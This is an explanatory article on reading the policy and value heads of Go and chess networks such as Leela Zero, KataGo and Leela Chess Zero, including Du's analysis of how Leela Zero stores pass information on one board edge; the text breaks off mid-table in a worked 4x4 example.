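# Reading the policy and value heads of game-playing neural networks

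## What policy and value heads compute

The neural networks that play Go, chess and similar board games at superhuman strength have two output parts, a policy head and a value head. The policy head scores every possible move, and the value head predicts who will win. Both take their input from the trunk, a much larger stack of layers that turns the board position into a few hundred board-shaped grids of numbers.

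The design comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi. DeepMind released neither network, so volunteers built their own. Leela Zero copies AlphaGo Zero almost exactly. KataGo, which also plays Go, adds many changes and is now stronger than Leela Zero. Leela Chess Zero applies the same design to chess. Anyone can download these networks, and researchers use them for interpretability, the study of how a network gets from its input to its output. The heads are a convenient place to start because they are small and the meaning of every output number is known in advance.

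### Passing and scoring in Go

In Go, Black and White take turns, starting with Black, on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which cross at 361 points. On each turn a player either places one stone on an empty point or passes. Stones do not move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an opposing group removes the whole group from the board. The ko rule forbids moves that bring back an earlier position.

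Two passes in a row normally end the game, and the players then count their scores. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced KataGo, summarises area scoring. Each player scores one point for every point on the board that they occupy or surround, and White, who plays second, receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The higher total wins. If every point on the board has an owner and komi is 7.5, Black needs at least 185 points to win. With 184, Black loses by half a point because White has 177 plus 7.5, or 184.5.

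For most of a Go game, passing wastes a turn, and strong players almost never do it. Passing becomes reasonable once the borders are closed and no stone gains anything, but it still depends on the score. Answering a pass with a pass fixes the result, so a player who is behind may prefer to play on and hope for a mistake. The exact rules also matter, and Leela Zero and KataGo learned to pass under somewhat different conditions. Leela Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go in which players who want the points for hopeless stones must capture them before counting, rather than agree to remove them. Wu relaxed this for KataGo, whose training games do not require players to capture stones inside territory that an algorithm can prove safe. KataGo also adds a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score.

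### What the heads learn from self-play

Neither program learns from human games. Each plays against itself, and before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations in many small steps. One step, a playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions examined so far. At each branch it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of a formula, which Wu gives for KataGo as

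$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gives the move. $N(c)$ counts the playouts that have gone through it, and $V(c)$ averages the network's value predictions for the positions found below it. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds one new position and evaluates it with the network. The right-hand term is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move's visits increase. Wu notes that if $V$ were the same for every move, the visits would settle roughly in proportion to $P$. The value predictions therefore account for most of the difference between the visit distribution and $P$.

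The visit counts become the policy head's training target. Suppose a search of 1,600 steps, the most that Leela Zero used in training, sends 1,200 playouts through one move, 300 through another and 100 through the pass. The target is then 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625 for these moves, and zero for everything else. The value head's target is simply the final result of the game, seen from the side of the player to move. KataGo's basic loss function, which training makes as small as possible, puts the two together:

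$$L = 1.5\,H(z,\hat z) + H(\pi,\hat\pi) + 3\cdot 10^{-5}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ marks the actual result, $\pi$ is the target from the search, hats mark the network's predictions and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. $H$ is the cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which for a given target $p$ is smallest when the prediction $q$ equals it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same two targets for Leela Chess Zero.

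A move's probability predicts the share of a search's visits it would get, not how many points it would gain. The policy head's training target changes as the network learns, because the search that produces the target uses the policy head. The policy head can learn the rules only from the fact that illegal moves get no visits. The programs add random noise to the policy at the start of each search to find unexpected moves, and with AlphaZero's target the policy head learns to predict the resulting visits too. Wu prunes most of these exploratory visits from KataGo's target. In his comparison of two 10-block networks, the one trained without this pruning put more probability on many bad moves near the edges of the board.

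Training the value head is difficult for a different reason, because each game supplies only one noisy, binary result. KataGo's main training run in the paper produced about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, so an average of about 57 positions shared each result. Partly for this reason, Wu also had KataGo predict the score and the owner of each point.

Either head can play on its own, without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 191-million-parameter network for Leela Chess Zero. When the network played the policy head's top move, it reached an Elo rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. When it tried each legal move and played the one with the best value prediction, it reached 2466 Elo and solved 97.2%, but this took about twenty times as much computation. So the network itself learns much of what is found through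 search during training.

### Leela Zero's largest network

Leela Zero's input consists of 18 grids of zeros and ones, each 19 by 19. Eight mark the stones of the player to move at the last eight time steps, and eight mark the opponent's. The other two are colour grids, one all ones when Black is to move and the other all ones when White is. AlphaGo Zero had only the first of these. Convolutions treat everything beyond the edge of the board as zero, so the edge is visible in a grid of ones but not in a grid of zeros, which gave Black a slight advantage. Leela Zero's second colour grid removes that advantage. The colour grids are also the only source of information about komi, since the other grids distinguish stones only as the player's own or the opponent's.

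After an initial convolution come 40 residual blocks, each working on 256 channels. A block computes a correction $f$ with two 3x3 convolutions and adds it to what it received:

$$x^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x^{(l)} + f_l(x^{(l)})\big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The 80 convolutions in the blocks hold 80 × 256 × 256 × 9 weights, or about 47 million, which is nearly all the weights in the network. A 3x3 convolution carries information one point in each direction, so a block, which has two convolutions, carries it two points. After the initial convolution and nine blocks, information can cross the whole board, so any point can in principle hold information about the entire position.

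Write $x_c(p)$ for the number in channel $c$ at point $p$ when the trunk has finished. The policy head begins with a 1x1 convolution, which mixes the 256 channels at each point into two. Normalisation follows, and once training is over it amounts to a fixed scale $\alpha$ and shift $\beta$. Then comes a ReLU:

$$h_k(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\alpha_k \sum_{c=1}^{256} A_{kc}\,x_c(p) + \beta_k\Big), \qquad k = 0, 1$$

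Two channels of 361 points make 722 numbers. A dense layer turns these into 362 logits, one for each point and one for the pass:

$$\ell_m = b_m + \sum_{k}\sum_{p} W_{m,(k,p)}\,h_k(p), \qquad P(m) = \frac{e^{\ell_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\ell_{m'}}}$$

The formula for $P(m)$ is the softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so converting a pass logit of 2 to a probability requires the other 361 logits.

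Only one ReLU separates the trunk from the logits. Increasing channel $c$ at point $p$ by one unit changes the logit of move $m$ by exactly $\sum_k W_{m,(k,p)}\,\alpha_k A_{kc}$, summed over whichever of the two channels $k$ are active at $p$. Each term depends only on the weights, so one can calculate it without running the network. The dense layer has no built-in link between an input point and the move at that point. All 722 numbers feed every logit, so any correspondence between points and moves is a result of training.

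The value head is one layer deeper. Its 1x1 convolution leaves a single channel, a dense layer makes 256 features out of that, and another dense layer makes one number:

$$g(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\alpha \sum_{c} a_c\,x_c(p) + \beta\Big)$$

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(d_j + \sum_{p} V_{jp}\,g(p)\Big), \qquad v = \tanh\Big(e + \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j f_j\Big)$$

The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1 with the same sign. A value $v$ near 1 means that the player to move should win, and a value near −1 means that the opponent should. The player to move has an estimated winning chance of $(1+v)/2$, so a value of −0.9 corresponds to 5%. The value head receives information from the trunk only through $g$, a single board-shaped grid of 361 non-negative numbers.

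Together the two heads contain about 355,000 weights, less than one per cent of the total.

### Other designs

KataGo's heads use global pooling, which summarises a channel over the whole board. For a channel $c$ with mean $\mu_c$ on a board of width $b$, the layer outputs $\mu_c$, $\mu_c (b-14)/10$ and the channel's maximum. KataGo includes the width-scaled mean because one network plays on all board sizes from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19.

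According to the appendix of Wu's paper, the policy head computes two sets of channels from the trunk, pools one set, and uses the result to shift each channel of the other by a constant. A final 1x1 convolution then gives the logits for the points on the board. A dense layer computes the pass logit from the pooled values, because a pass has no location. Wu also trained a version without global pooling in the residual blocks and the policy head, except for the pass logit. That version needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

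The value head replaces the maximum with $\mu_c\big((b-14)^2-10\big)/100$, since differences in score grow with the square of the board's width. On a 19 by 19 board, the two scaled means are $0.5\,\mu_c$ and $0.15\,\mu_c$. The part of KataGo's value head that predicts the winner therefore depends only on the average of each channel. Unlike Leela Zero's dense layer, it cannot weigh one corner of the board differently from another.

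KataGo also receives as input some facts that Leela Zero has to compute, including how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group has when there are three or fewer, which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a running series of capture threats), and which areas are safe even if their owner only passes. Leela Zero is therefore better suited to studying how a network derives such facts.

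Leela Chess Zero still has to predict the winner, even though chess has no pass move. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes convolutional networks in which each residual block averages every channel over the board and uses the averages to rescale and shift the channels. The current policy head of these networks is fully convolutional. It produces 80 grids of 8 by 8, and a fixed table selects the 1,858 possible moves from them. An older format has a dense layer, like Leela Zero's.

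Newer Leela Chess Zero networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, with one token for each of the 64 squares. Attention lets every square draw on every other in a single layer. From the final vector $y_s$ of each square the policy head computes one vector for the square as a starting point and another for it as a destination, and the logit for a move from $s$ to $t$ is their scaled product:

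$$\ell(s \to t) = \frac{(Q\,y_s)\cdot(K\,y_t)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This gives a 64 by 64 table, with some extra handling for pawn promotions. Each move's logit depends only on the final vectors of its two squares, a property that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues relied on in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a study of a 109-million-parameter network of this kind. The value head averages all 64 vectors, then reduces the average to 128 features and those to three logits for win, draw and loss. BT4, the 191-million-parameter network that *Chessformer* evaluates and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from, has 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square.

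| Network | Scores for moves on the board | Score for passing | From board to predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Dense layer on 2 channels | Same dense layer | Dense layers on 1 channel, then tanh |
| KataGo, 2020 design | 1x1 convolution, shifted by pooled values | Dense layer on pooled values | Channel means, then dense layers; win, loss or no result |
| Leela Chess Zero, convolutional | Convolutions only | None | 32 channels, 128 features; win, draw or loss |
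| Leela Chess Zero, transformer | Product of two square vectors | None | Mean over 64 squares, 128 features; win, draw or loss |

KataGo has since moved to transformers too. Its main networks were convolutional for several years, lately with what its release notes call a nested residual bottleneck structure. According to the KataGo training site, version 1.17.0 of 29 July 2026 was the first official release to support transformers, and the project uploaded the first ones to its public training run on 25 August. The strongest network on the site, kata1-tf3-b11c768, is one of these transformers. Version 1.13.0 had already introduced new heads for the policy and for error prediction in 2023, so the program's code is a better source for the layout of a current network's heads than the 2020 paper, which describes the older networks.

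### Passing and winning belong to no point

The trunk keeps the shape of the board from the first layer to the last, so the natural place to store the score of a move at a given point is that point's own entry in some channel. The score for passing and the estimate of who will win don't belong to any one point. KataGo and the chess transformers handle this by design, with an average over the board. Leela Zero has no pooling, so its trunk can only write numbers at board points, where they may interfere with information about the stones, and its dense layers can only add up those numbers. The equations permit almost any arrangement, so finding where Leela Zero keeps these two quantities requires examining the trained network.

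Both the weights and the activations of a network can be examined. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every position. The network uses them to compute the activations for each position. The weights are a good place to start with the pass move, because the 722 weights that produce its logit can be laid out as two pictures of the board.

Other methods work on activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the owner of a point, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. The logit lens applies the final head to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing. Activation patching tests for cause and effect by replacing some activations with those from another position and measuring how much the output changes.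 In the chess experiments that Sandmann and colleagues repeated, the other position differs by a small edit, often a single piece, and the patch covers one square at a time. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input.

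## Reading the pass move from the policy head's weights

In Leela Zero, the pass logit is a weighted sum of 722 numbers, two for each point on the board. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied Leela Zero's largest network and found that this sum depends mainly on 19 of them, the top row of one channel. The analysis takes only a few plots, and it led to a testable prediction about the network's behaviour.

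### From two channels to two maps

Du first ran the network on one position and plotted $h_0$ and $h_1$, the two channels that the policy head computes before its dense layer. Both looked like the final policy, with high values at the most probable moves, though on different scales. But $h_0$ was shifted down by one row, with an extra row at the top and the bottom row of the board missing.

The dense layer has to undo this shift, or the moves would come out in the wrong places. Its weights form a matrix with 362 rows, one for each move, and 722 columns, one for each input. Du plotted this matrix and saw roughly two identity matrices side by side. An identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it copies its input. Here each diagonal also has a scale, $s_0$ or $s_1$, and the diagonal for $h_0$ is displaced so that each move draws on the point one row below its own. If $p{\downarrow}$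 is the point below $p$, the logit of a move at $p$ is roughly

$$\ell_p \approx b_p + s_0\,h_0(p{\downarrow}) + s_1\,h_1(p)$$

Moves on the bottom row have no point below them, so their scores have to come from $h_1$ alone.

For moves on the board, the dense layer does little more than copy, although it has 261,364 weights. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes a policy head that drops this layer and uses the 361 values of a single channel directly as logits. That head has no output for the pass. In Leela Zero, the pass is the only move whose logit the dense layer cannot copy from a point on the board.

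The weights for the pass are the last row of the matrix. Du split this row into its two halves and folded each back into a 19 by 19 map. Drawn on the same colour scale, the two maps looked very different. The top row of the $h_0$ map stood out clearly. The $h_1$ map was weaker and uneven, and its strongest weights were on the third row from the bottom. The pass logit is therefore approximately

$$\ell_{\text{pass}} \approx b_{\text{pass}} + \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top row}} W_{\text{pass},(0,p)}\,h_0(p) + \sum_{p} W_{\text{pass},(1,p)}\,h_1(p)$$

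where the weights in the second sum are small.

This explains why $h_0$ holds each move's score one row below the move's own point. If it kept the scores at their own points, a good move on the top line would change the pass logit. Shifting them down leaves the 19 points of the top row free for information about passing. A convolution can easily make this shift with a 3x3 filter whose only non-zero weight is on the point directly above. The padding above the top row is zero, so the new top row is blank.

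### Back to channels 24 and 166

The 1x1 convolution in front of the dense layer has 256 weights for $h_0$ and 256 for $h_1$, one per trunk channel. Du found that channel 24 has the largest positive weight for $h_0$, and channel 166 has the largest for $h_1$. After the last block, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. In general, the channels with positive weights highlight the best moves, and those with negative weights mark illegal ones.

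The trunk channels that feed $h_0$ have the same shift. A 1x1 convolution works on each point separately, so it cannot move anything from one row to another. The shift therefore happens somewhere in the trunk.

This ranking says more about ordinary moves than about passing. The 1x1 convolution uses the same weights at every point, so channel 24 has the same weight in the top row as anywhere else. Its weight could be large only because the channel helps to score the moves on the board. To find out which channels supply the pass score, one would have to look at the activations in the top row and compare

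$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top row}} W_{\text{pass},(0,p)}\,\alpha_0\,A_{0c}\,x_c(p)$$

for each channel $c$ over many positions. Du left open how the network works out whether passing is good, and how the result gets to the top edge.

Anyone with the weights file can repeat the analysis of the pass row. Leela Zero, written by Pascutto and other contributors, reads one array from each line of the file. For a network with 40 blocks, line 330 holds the dense layer's weights, and the last 722 numbers on that line are the pass row. The first 361 of these belong to one channel and the rest to the other.

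Which edge counts as the top depends on how one draws the arrays. Du puts the first row at the top, while Leela Zero's own text display prints it at the bottom. Du also describes the displaced diagonal as skipping one column in every 19. A one-row shift looks like that if the 361 points are listed column by column, but Leela Zero's code lists them row by row, which would put the diagonal 19 places off. Someone who repeats the analysis should therefore check all four edges before concluding that the top one is unimportant.

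### An example on a 3x3 board

An invented example shows how the two parts of the sum interact. On a board of 3 by 3 points, position B is position A after a half-turn. Passing is equally good in both, so suppose that the top row of the shifted channel holds 2, 1 and 1 in both positions. Each of these three points has a pass weight of 0.5. In the other channel, only the points in the bottom row have pass weights, each 0.25. Position A has its good moves at the bottom, where this channel holds 1, 2 and 1. In position B these numbers are at the top, and the bottom row holds zeros. All biases are zero.

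| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted channel, top row (weight 0.5) | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Other channel, bottom row (weight 0.25) | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pass logit | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The half-turn only rearranges the other nine logits, so the sum of their exponentials, $S$, stays the same. The odds of passing are $e^{\ell_{\text{pass}}}/S$, and they are higher in position A by a factor of $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7.

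The ratio of the probabilities depends on $S$. If $S$ is 2,000, the pass has a probability of 0.99% in A and 0.37% in B, and the ratio is still 2.7. If $S$ is only 20, the probabilities are 50% and 27%, and the ratio falls to 1.9, because a difference of one logit has a smaller relative effect on a probability that is already large.

### Four equivalent boards

Du tested the reading in much the same way. The weights on the third row from the bottom imply that high values of $h_1$ in that row should make a pass more probable. It's generally hard to tell which positions produce high activations at a given point, but $h_1$ resembles the policy, so Du made up a position whose most probable moves lay on that row and compared it with three rotated or reflected versions.

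The rules of Go treat all four boards alike, and the policy for ordinary moves looked essentially the same on each. Du predicted that the first board would get a higher pass probability than the others, and it did. The post gives different sizes for the effect: "twice" in the introduction, 2 to 3 times in the main text, and triple in the appendix.

If the other scores stay fixed and the pass probability is small, a factor of 2 in that probability corresponds to a difference of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ logits, and a factor of 3 to $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. At larger probabilities, the same ratio requires a larger difference. Going from 10% to 30%, for example, takes about 1.35 logits.

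The result is good evidence for the weak weights on $h_1$, because without the weight maps there would be little reason to expect any difference between the boards, let alone to pick the right one. However, the test used only one set of artificial boards, and a random guess would have picked the right one a quarter of the time. The test also does not address the main finding, which concerns the strong weights on the top row of $h_0$.

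There is a further possibility to rule out. The trunk does not treat rotated boards identically, so the top row of $h_0$ could also differ between the four boards and account for some of the change. Because the pass logit is an exact sum, simple arithmetic can separate the two. For the first board and any of the others, the contribution of the third row from the bottom to the difference is

$$\Delta = \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{third row}} W_{\text{pass},(1,p)}\,\big(h_1^{\text{first}}(p) - h_1^{\text{other}}(p)\big)$$

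If $\Delta$ comes to between 0.7 and 1.1, the third row explains the effect. If it is much smaller, something else contributed.

The extra weight has no obvious strategic reason. A good move on the third line is a reason to keep playing, whichever side of the board it is on, yet only one of the four sides has the weight. The weight is probably a side effect of training. It would do little harm in most real positions, because a good move also has a high logit of its own, which leaves little probability for the pass.

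### Random rotations during search

According to Pascutto's code, for each evaluation during play, Leela Zero picks one of the board's eight rotations and reflections at random (one of the eight leaves the board unchanged). It runs the network on the resulting board and moves the scores back to their original points. The pass has no point, so its probability needs no such step. The program caches the result and reuses it if the same position comes up. A separate mode runs all eight versions and averages the results.

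Averaging would remove the difference between Du's four boards, since all four produce the same eight inputs. It would not remove the extra probability. Suppose the pass normally gets probability $p$, but gets $rp$ when the good moves are on the third row from the bottom. Two of the eight versions put them there, one a mirror image of the other. If the network treats these two alike, the average is

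$$\frac{6p + 2rp}{8} = p\,\frac{3+r}{4}$$

which is $1.25p$ for $r=2$ and $1.5p$ for $r=3$.

In normal play, each position has a one in four chance of getting the higher pass probability, and it keeps the value it gets for as long as the result is in the cache. The differences average out only across the many positions in a search tree.

Search should limit the damage in any case, because the policy head's influence on a move shrinks with each visit. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website, offers some support for this. It describes an attack that makes KataGo pass when it shouldn't, and the attack fails when KataGo uses even a small amount of search. KataGo is a different program with a different weakness, but a small pass probability that is off by a factor of 2 or 3 seems easier to correct than a pass that loses the game.

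Asymmetries of this kind also appear in win rates. In *Minor AI Bug*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, users discussed how Leela Zero gave different win rates for symmetric positions. One user thought that differences below 1% were mostly a non-issue.

Training on every rotation and reflection of a position would tend to make a network treat them alike, but it doesn't guarantee this for positions unlike those in training. *Emergent equivariance in deep ensembles* proves that, with such training and in the limit of very wide layers, the average of many networks respects the symmetry for any input and at every stage of training, but each individual network can still break it. Du's boards are artificial and Leela Zero is one network of finite width, so this result gives no reason to expect equal pass probabilities.

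### Why an edge, and why not a corner

After seeing the result, Du conjectured that the network keeps other information at the edges because most games use them less than the rest of the board, so storing it there interferes with few moves. Du also pointed out a problem with this explanation. Games use the corners even less, so storing the information there would interfere with even fewer moves.

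Part of the answer may be that convolutions can recognise the edges easily. Leela Zero's two colour grids add up to 1 at every point on the board, and the padding around them is 0. Let $u(p)$ be this sum at the point directly above $p$. A filter that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - u(p)\big)$$

gives 1 along the top row and 0 everywhere else, whichever colour is to move. Later layers can use this map to treat the top row differently.

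Work on image networks confirms that padding has this effect in practice. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that zero padding leads convolutional networks to encode absolute position, which they don't do without padding. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) compares versions of VGG, a standard image network, trained with and without padding. The versions without padding did much worse at finding the salient object in an image and at assigning each pixel to a category.

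*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that convolutional layers can use absolute location even far from the border. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a single convolutional layer followed by a global maximum classifies the location of a patch perfectly. None of these studies covers where a network stores information about the whole input. They show that Leela Zero could easily distinguish its top row from the others, which is necessary for Du's finding but doesn't explain it.

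Padding doesn't explain why the network prefers an edge to a corner either. If $v(p)$ is the sum of the colour grids at the point to the left of $p$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - u(p) - v(p)\big)$$

is 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. One filter is enough in both cases.

The shift suggests a reason to use an edge rather than a corner. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so the simplest way for it to make room is to shift the whole channel, which frees an entire row or column. Clearing a single corner while leaving the other 360 points in place takes an operation that works differently in that corner. An edge is also closer. A point is on average 9 steps from the top row but about 12 from a given corner, even if diagonal steps count as one, and each block can carry information only two steps. The dense layer can then add up what has arrived at the edge's 19 points.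 An edge would have these advantages in any network with Leela Zero's design, but whether they influenced Leela Zero's training is unknown.

Du also saw channels with high activations along the other edges. Some may be related to predicting the winner, but Du had no concrete hypothesis about what they represent.

An experiment could test Du's explanation that the network uses the edge because it is mostly empty. A reader commenting on Du's post suggested giving a network some space outside the board, so that it would not have to use the top row for passing. If a network trained this way kept its pass information in the extra space and no longer shifted any channels, that would support the explanation. Finding that it still used the top row would count against it.

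### Ways to misread the weights

The pass weights multiply $h_0$ and $h_1$ after normalisation, so the two maps need no correction. The weights of the 1x1 convolution come before it, and there normalisation matters. Leela Zero's code computes

$$h_k(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\sum_c A_{kc}\,x_c(p) - m_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + 10^{-5}}}\right)$$

with a separate mean $m_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each of the two channels. If the variances were 4 and 0.25, for example, the same weight $A_{kc}$ would count four times as much in the second channel as in the first. The divisor is always positive, so the signs of the weights and their order within one channel remain valid. Comparing a weight for $h_0$ with one for $h_1$ requires dividing each by its own divisor first.

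File formats differ on this point. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Weights file format*, its files already include normalisation in the convolution weights. The old normalisation fields remain but contain only zeros. Code written for Leela Zero's files would therefore apply a correction that Leela Chess Zero's weights don't need.

A large weight also has no effect if its input is always zero, and the ReLU produces many zeros. The contribution to the pass logit is the weight times the activation, so the two maps need to be read alongside activations from many positions. Even if its activations are nonzero, the top row of $h_0$ would only add a constant to the pass logit if it held the same numbers in every position. The pass could still become more probable near the end of a game, because the logits of the other moves fall as good moves run out. Plotting the top row's contribution move by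 move over whole games would show whether it responds to the position.

The weights are ambiguous in a similar way. Adding the same amount to the weights from one input to all 362 moves changes every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a pass weight has meaning only relative to the weights for the other moves. Subtracting each input's average weight over all moves from its pass weight removes this ambiguity. The correction is probably small in Leela Zero, since most inputs have only one or two large weights among the 362, but it could change the interpretation in a head whose dense layer does more than copy its inputs.

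### One network, one edge

Du analysed a single network, and the choice of the top edge can't be a general rule. Rotating every filter in Leela Zero's largest network by a quarter-turn, and rearranging the dense layers' weights to match, would produce a network that plays exactly as well but keeps its pass information on the left or right edge. Since Go has no preferred direction, a new training run could presumably end up with any of the four edges. Networks without pooling might still generally use some edge and shift other channels out of the way.

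Checking this would require several independently trained networks. Du suggested looking at smaller versions of Leela Zero and at earlier stages of its training, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the pass analysis on another network. Much of the later work on game-playing networks, including that of Sandmann and colleagues, is about chess, which has no pass move.

The closest comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a recurrent convolutional network that plays it. This network must also represent something that belongs to no particular square, the next action. Four channels, one for each direction, mark this action at the player's own square. Four more spread it over the whole grid and pass it to the final layers.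 The researchers could make the network choose a different action in 99.7% of cases by changing these last four channels. They report that their results replicate on four other independently trained networks.

Unlike Leela Zero, the Sokoban network has pooling inside its layers, which gives it an easy way to copy a number to every square. This fits the idea that Leela Zero uses an edge because it lacks pooling, but it is weak support because the two networks also differ in their game, training and recurrent structure. The Sokoban network may also have a parallel to the shifted channels. It extends its planned paths with filters that follow a common pattern, and in many of them the pattern is displaced by about a square, as one would expect if some channels kept their contents slightly out of place.

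KataGo's pass weights can't be mapped onto the board this way, because Wu's design computes the pass logit from pooled channels. No weight belongs to a particular row, so the head cannot weight one side of the board more than another, though the trunk still can. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives global pooling because networks encode it in the choice of channel. If one of KataGo's channels responds more strongly to good moves at the bottom of the board than at the top, its average will change when the board is turned, and the pass logit may change with it. Du's comparison of equivalent boards would also reveal this, since it needs only the pass probabilities.

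## Reading the board's value from the value head's weights

The value head is harder to read than the pass weights because it has an extra layer between the board and the output. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du worked backwards through this head from the predicted result to the trunk, and found that its weights compare two sets of points that alternate like the colours of a chessboard.

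### From the value to the score behind it

The last step in the head is the tanh, which keeps the sign. If $u$ is the pre-tanh score, then

$$v = \tanh u, \qquad P(\text{win}) = \frac{1+v}{2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2u}}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+v}{1-v}$$

so $2u$ is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Du's example is a position with White to play and a value of −0.938. White's winning chance is 0.062/2, or about 3%, and the pre-tanh score is about −1.72.

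The pre-tanh score is better for measuring how much a component contributes, because the tanh compresses differences in one-sided positions. Raising $u$ by 0.1 raises the value by about 0.1 in an even position, but by only about 0.013 in Du's example. *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) also analyses the number before the final squashing function, in the value network of ELF OpenGo (Facebook's version of AlphaGo Zero). Leela Zero can load ELF OpenGo's weights, but the value they give is always for Black, so users have to reverse its sign when White is to move.

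### Six positive weights and 49 negative ones

The pre-tanh score $u$ is a bias plus a weighted sum of 256 features. Du found that 6 of the weights are positive, 49 are negative, and the other 201 are smaller than 1e-7 in magnitude. The features come from a ReLU, so they are never negative, and the sign of a feature's weight determines whether it can raise or lower the player's predicted chances. The 201 tiny weights hardly matter, because even if each of their features reached 1,000, together they would change $u$ by at most about 0.02.

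The imbalance between 6 and 49 doesn't make the network pessimistic. Multiplying a feature's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes nothing in the result, so one feature can do the work of several. In principle, two features are enough to represent any difference $D$, positive or negative, since

$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}(D) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-D)$$

The tiny weights may belong to features that stopped working during training. If a feature is zero in every training position, changing its output weight doesn't affect the predictions, so only the penalty on large weights still changes that weight. AlphaGo Zero's training, which Leela Zero copies, includes such a penalty. If each step shrinks the weight by a small fraction $\epsilon$, going from 0.1 to 1e-7 takes about $14/\epsilon$ steps.

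*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes something similar in image networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation. After training, some filters did not respond to any input, but this did not happen when the researchers removed the penalty. According to *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020), weight decay shrinks parameters to zero once they can no longer train. Both papers are about convolutional filters, whereas Leela Zero's 256 features come from a dense layer without normalisation. Running the network on many positions would show whether the 201 features are always zero.

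72,561 of the 92,416 weights in the first dense layer feed features that have almost no effect. This fits Du's broader impression that Leela Zero uses its parameters inefficiently.

### Two offset checkerboards

Each feature has 361 input weights, one for each point of the single grid $g$, which Du calls the value board. Du folded these weights back into maps for all 55 features that matter. Every map had a checkerboard pattern, and the pattern for the positive features was offset by one column from the pattern for the negative ones. On a strict checkerboard, a shift of one column swaps the two colours. Roughly speaking, then, high numbers on one colour of squares favour the player to move, and high numbers on the other colour favour the opponent:

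$$u \approx e + \kappa \sum_p s(p)\,g(p)$$

where $s(p)$ is 1 on the first colour and −1 on the second, $e$ is the bias and $\kappa$ is a positive scale.

This is less exact than the map for the pass logit because of the second ReLU. The effect of a small change at point $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial g(p)} = \sum_{j:\,f_j>0} w_j V_{jp}$$

and it depends on which features are active in the position. Du's summary maps add up the weights within each group, so they don't show which features are active together. Calculating the expression above for a few hundred positions would show whether the effective map stays the same.

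Unlike the top row, a perfect checkerboard stays the same under every rotation and reflection of the board. The board is 19 points wide, an odd number, so each point moves to a point of the same colour. Comparing rotated positions, as Du did for the pass, would therefore not reveal the checkerboard. Du did not report a behavioural test of the value reading.

According to Leela Zero's README, the value head comes last in the weights file, after the trunk and the policy head, and dense weights are ordered by output, then input. So for the 40-block network, the 256 output weights are on line 338, the maps are on line 336, with 361 numbers per feature, and the weights from the trunk's channels to the value board are on line 332.

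### From 256 channels to one grid

Those last weights are more evenly distributed than the corresponding policy-head weights. Du reports that all of them are above 1e-5 and that a few channels contribute most, but no channel has as clear a role as channel 166 does in the policy.

As long as the numbers on the value board stay above zero, channel $c$ adds approximately

$$\kappa\,\alpha\,a_c \sum_p s(p)\,x_c(p)$$

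to the pre-tanh score. A channel with the same number at every point adds next to nothing, however large its weight $a_c$ is. This expression, averaged over many positions, would give a better ranking of the channels than the weights alone.

The one-row shift between channels 24 and 166 reverses every sign in the sum. If the two channels have weights of the same sign in the value head, a good move therefore raises the predicted result through one channel and lowers it through the other.

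### A 4x4 example

Suppose the pre-tanh score on an invented 4 by 4 board is half the difference between the dark squares' total and the light squares' total. Each of the eight dark squares holds 0.625 and each of the eight light squares holds 0.375, so the totals are 5 and 3.

| Change to the board | Dark total | Light total | Pre-tanh score | Value | Winning chance |
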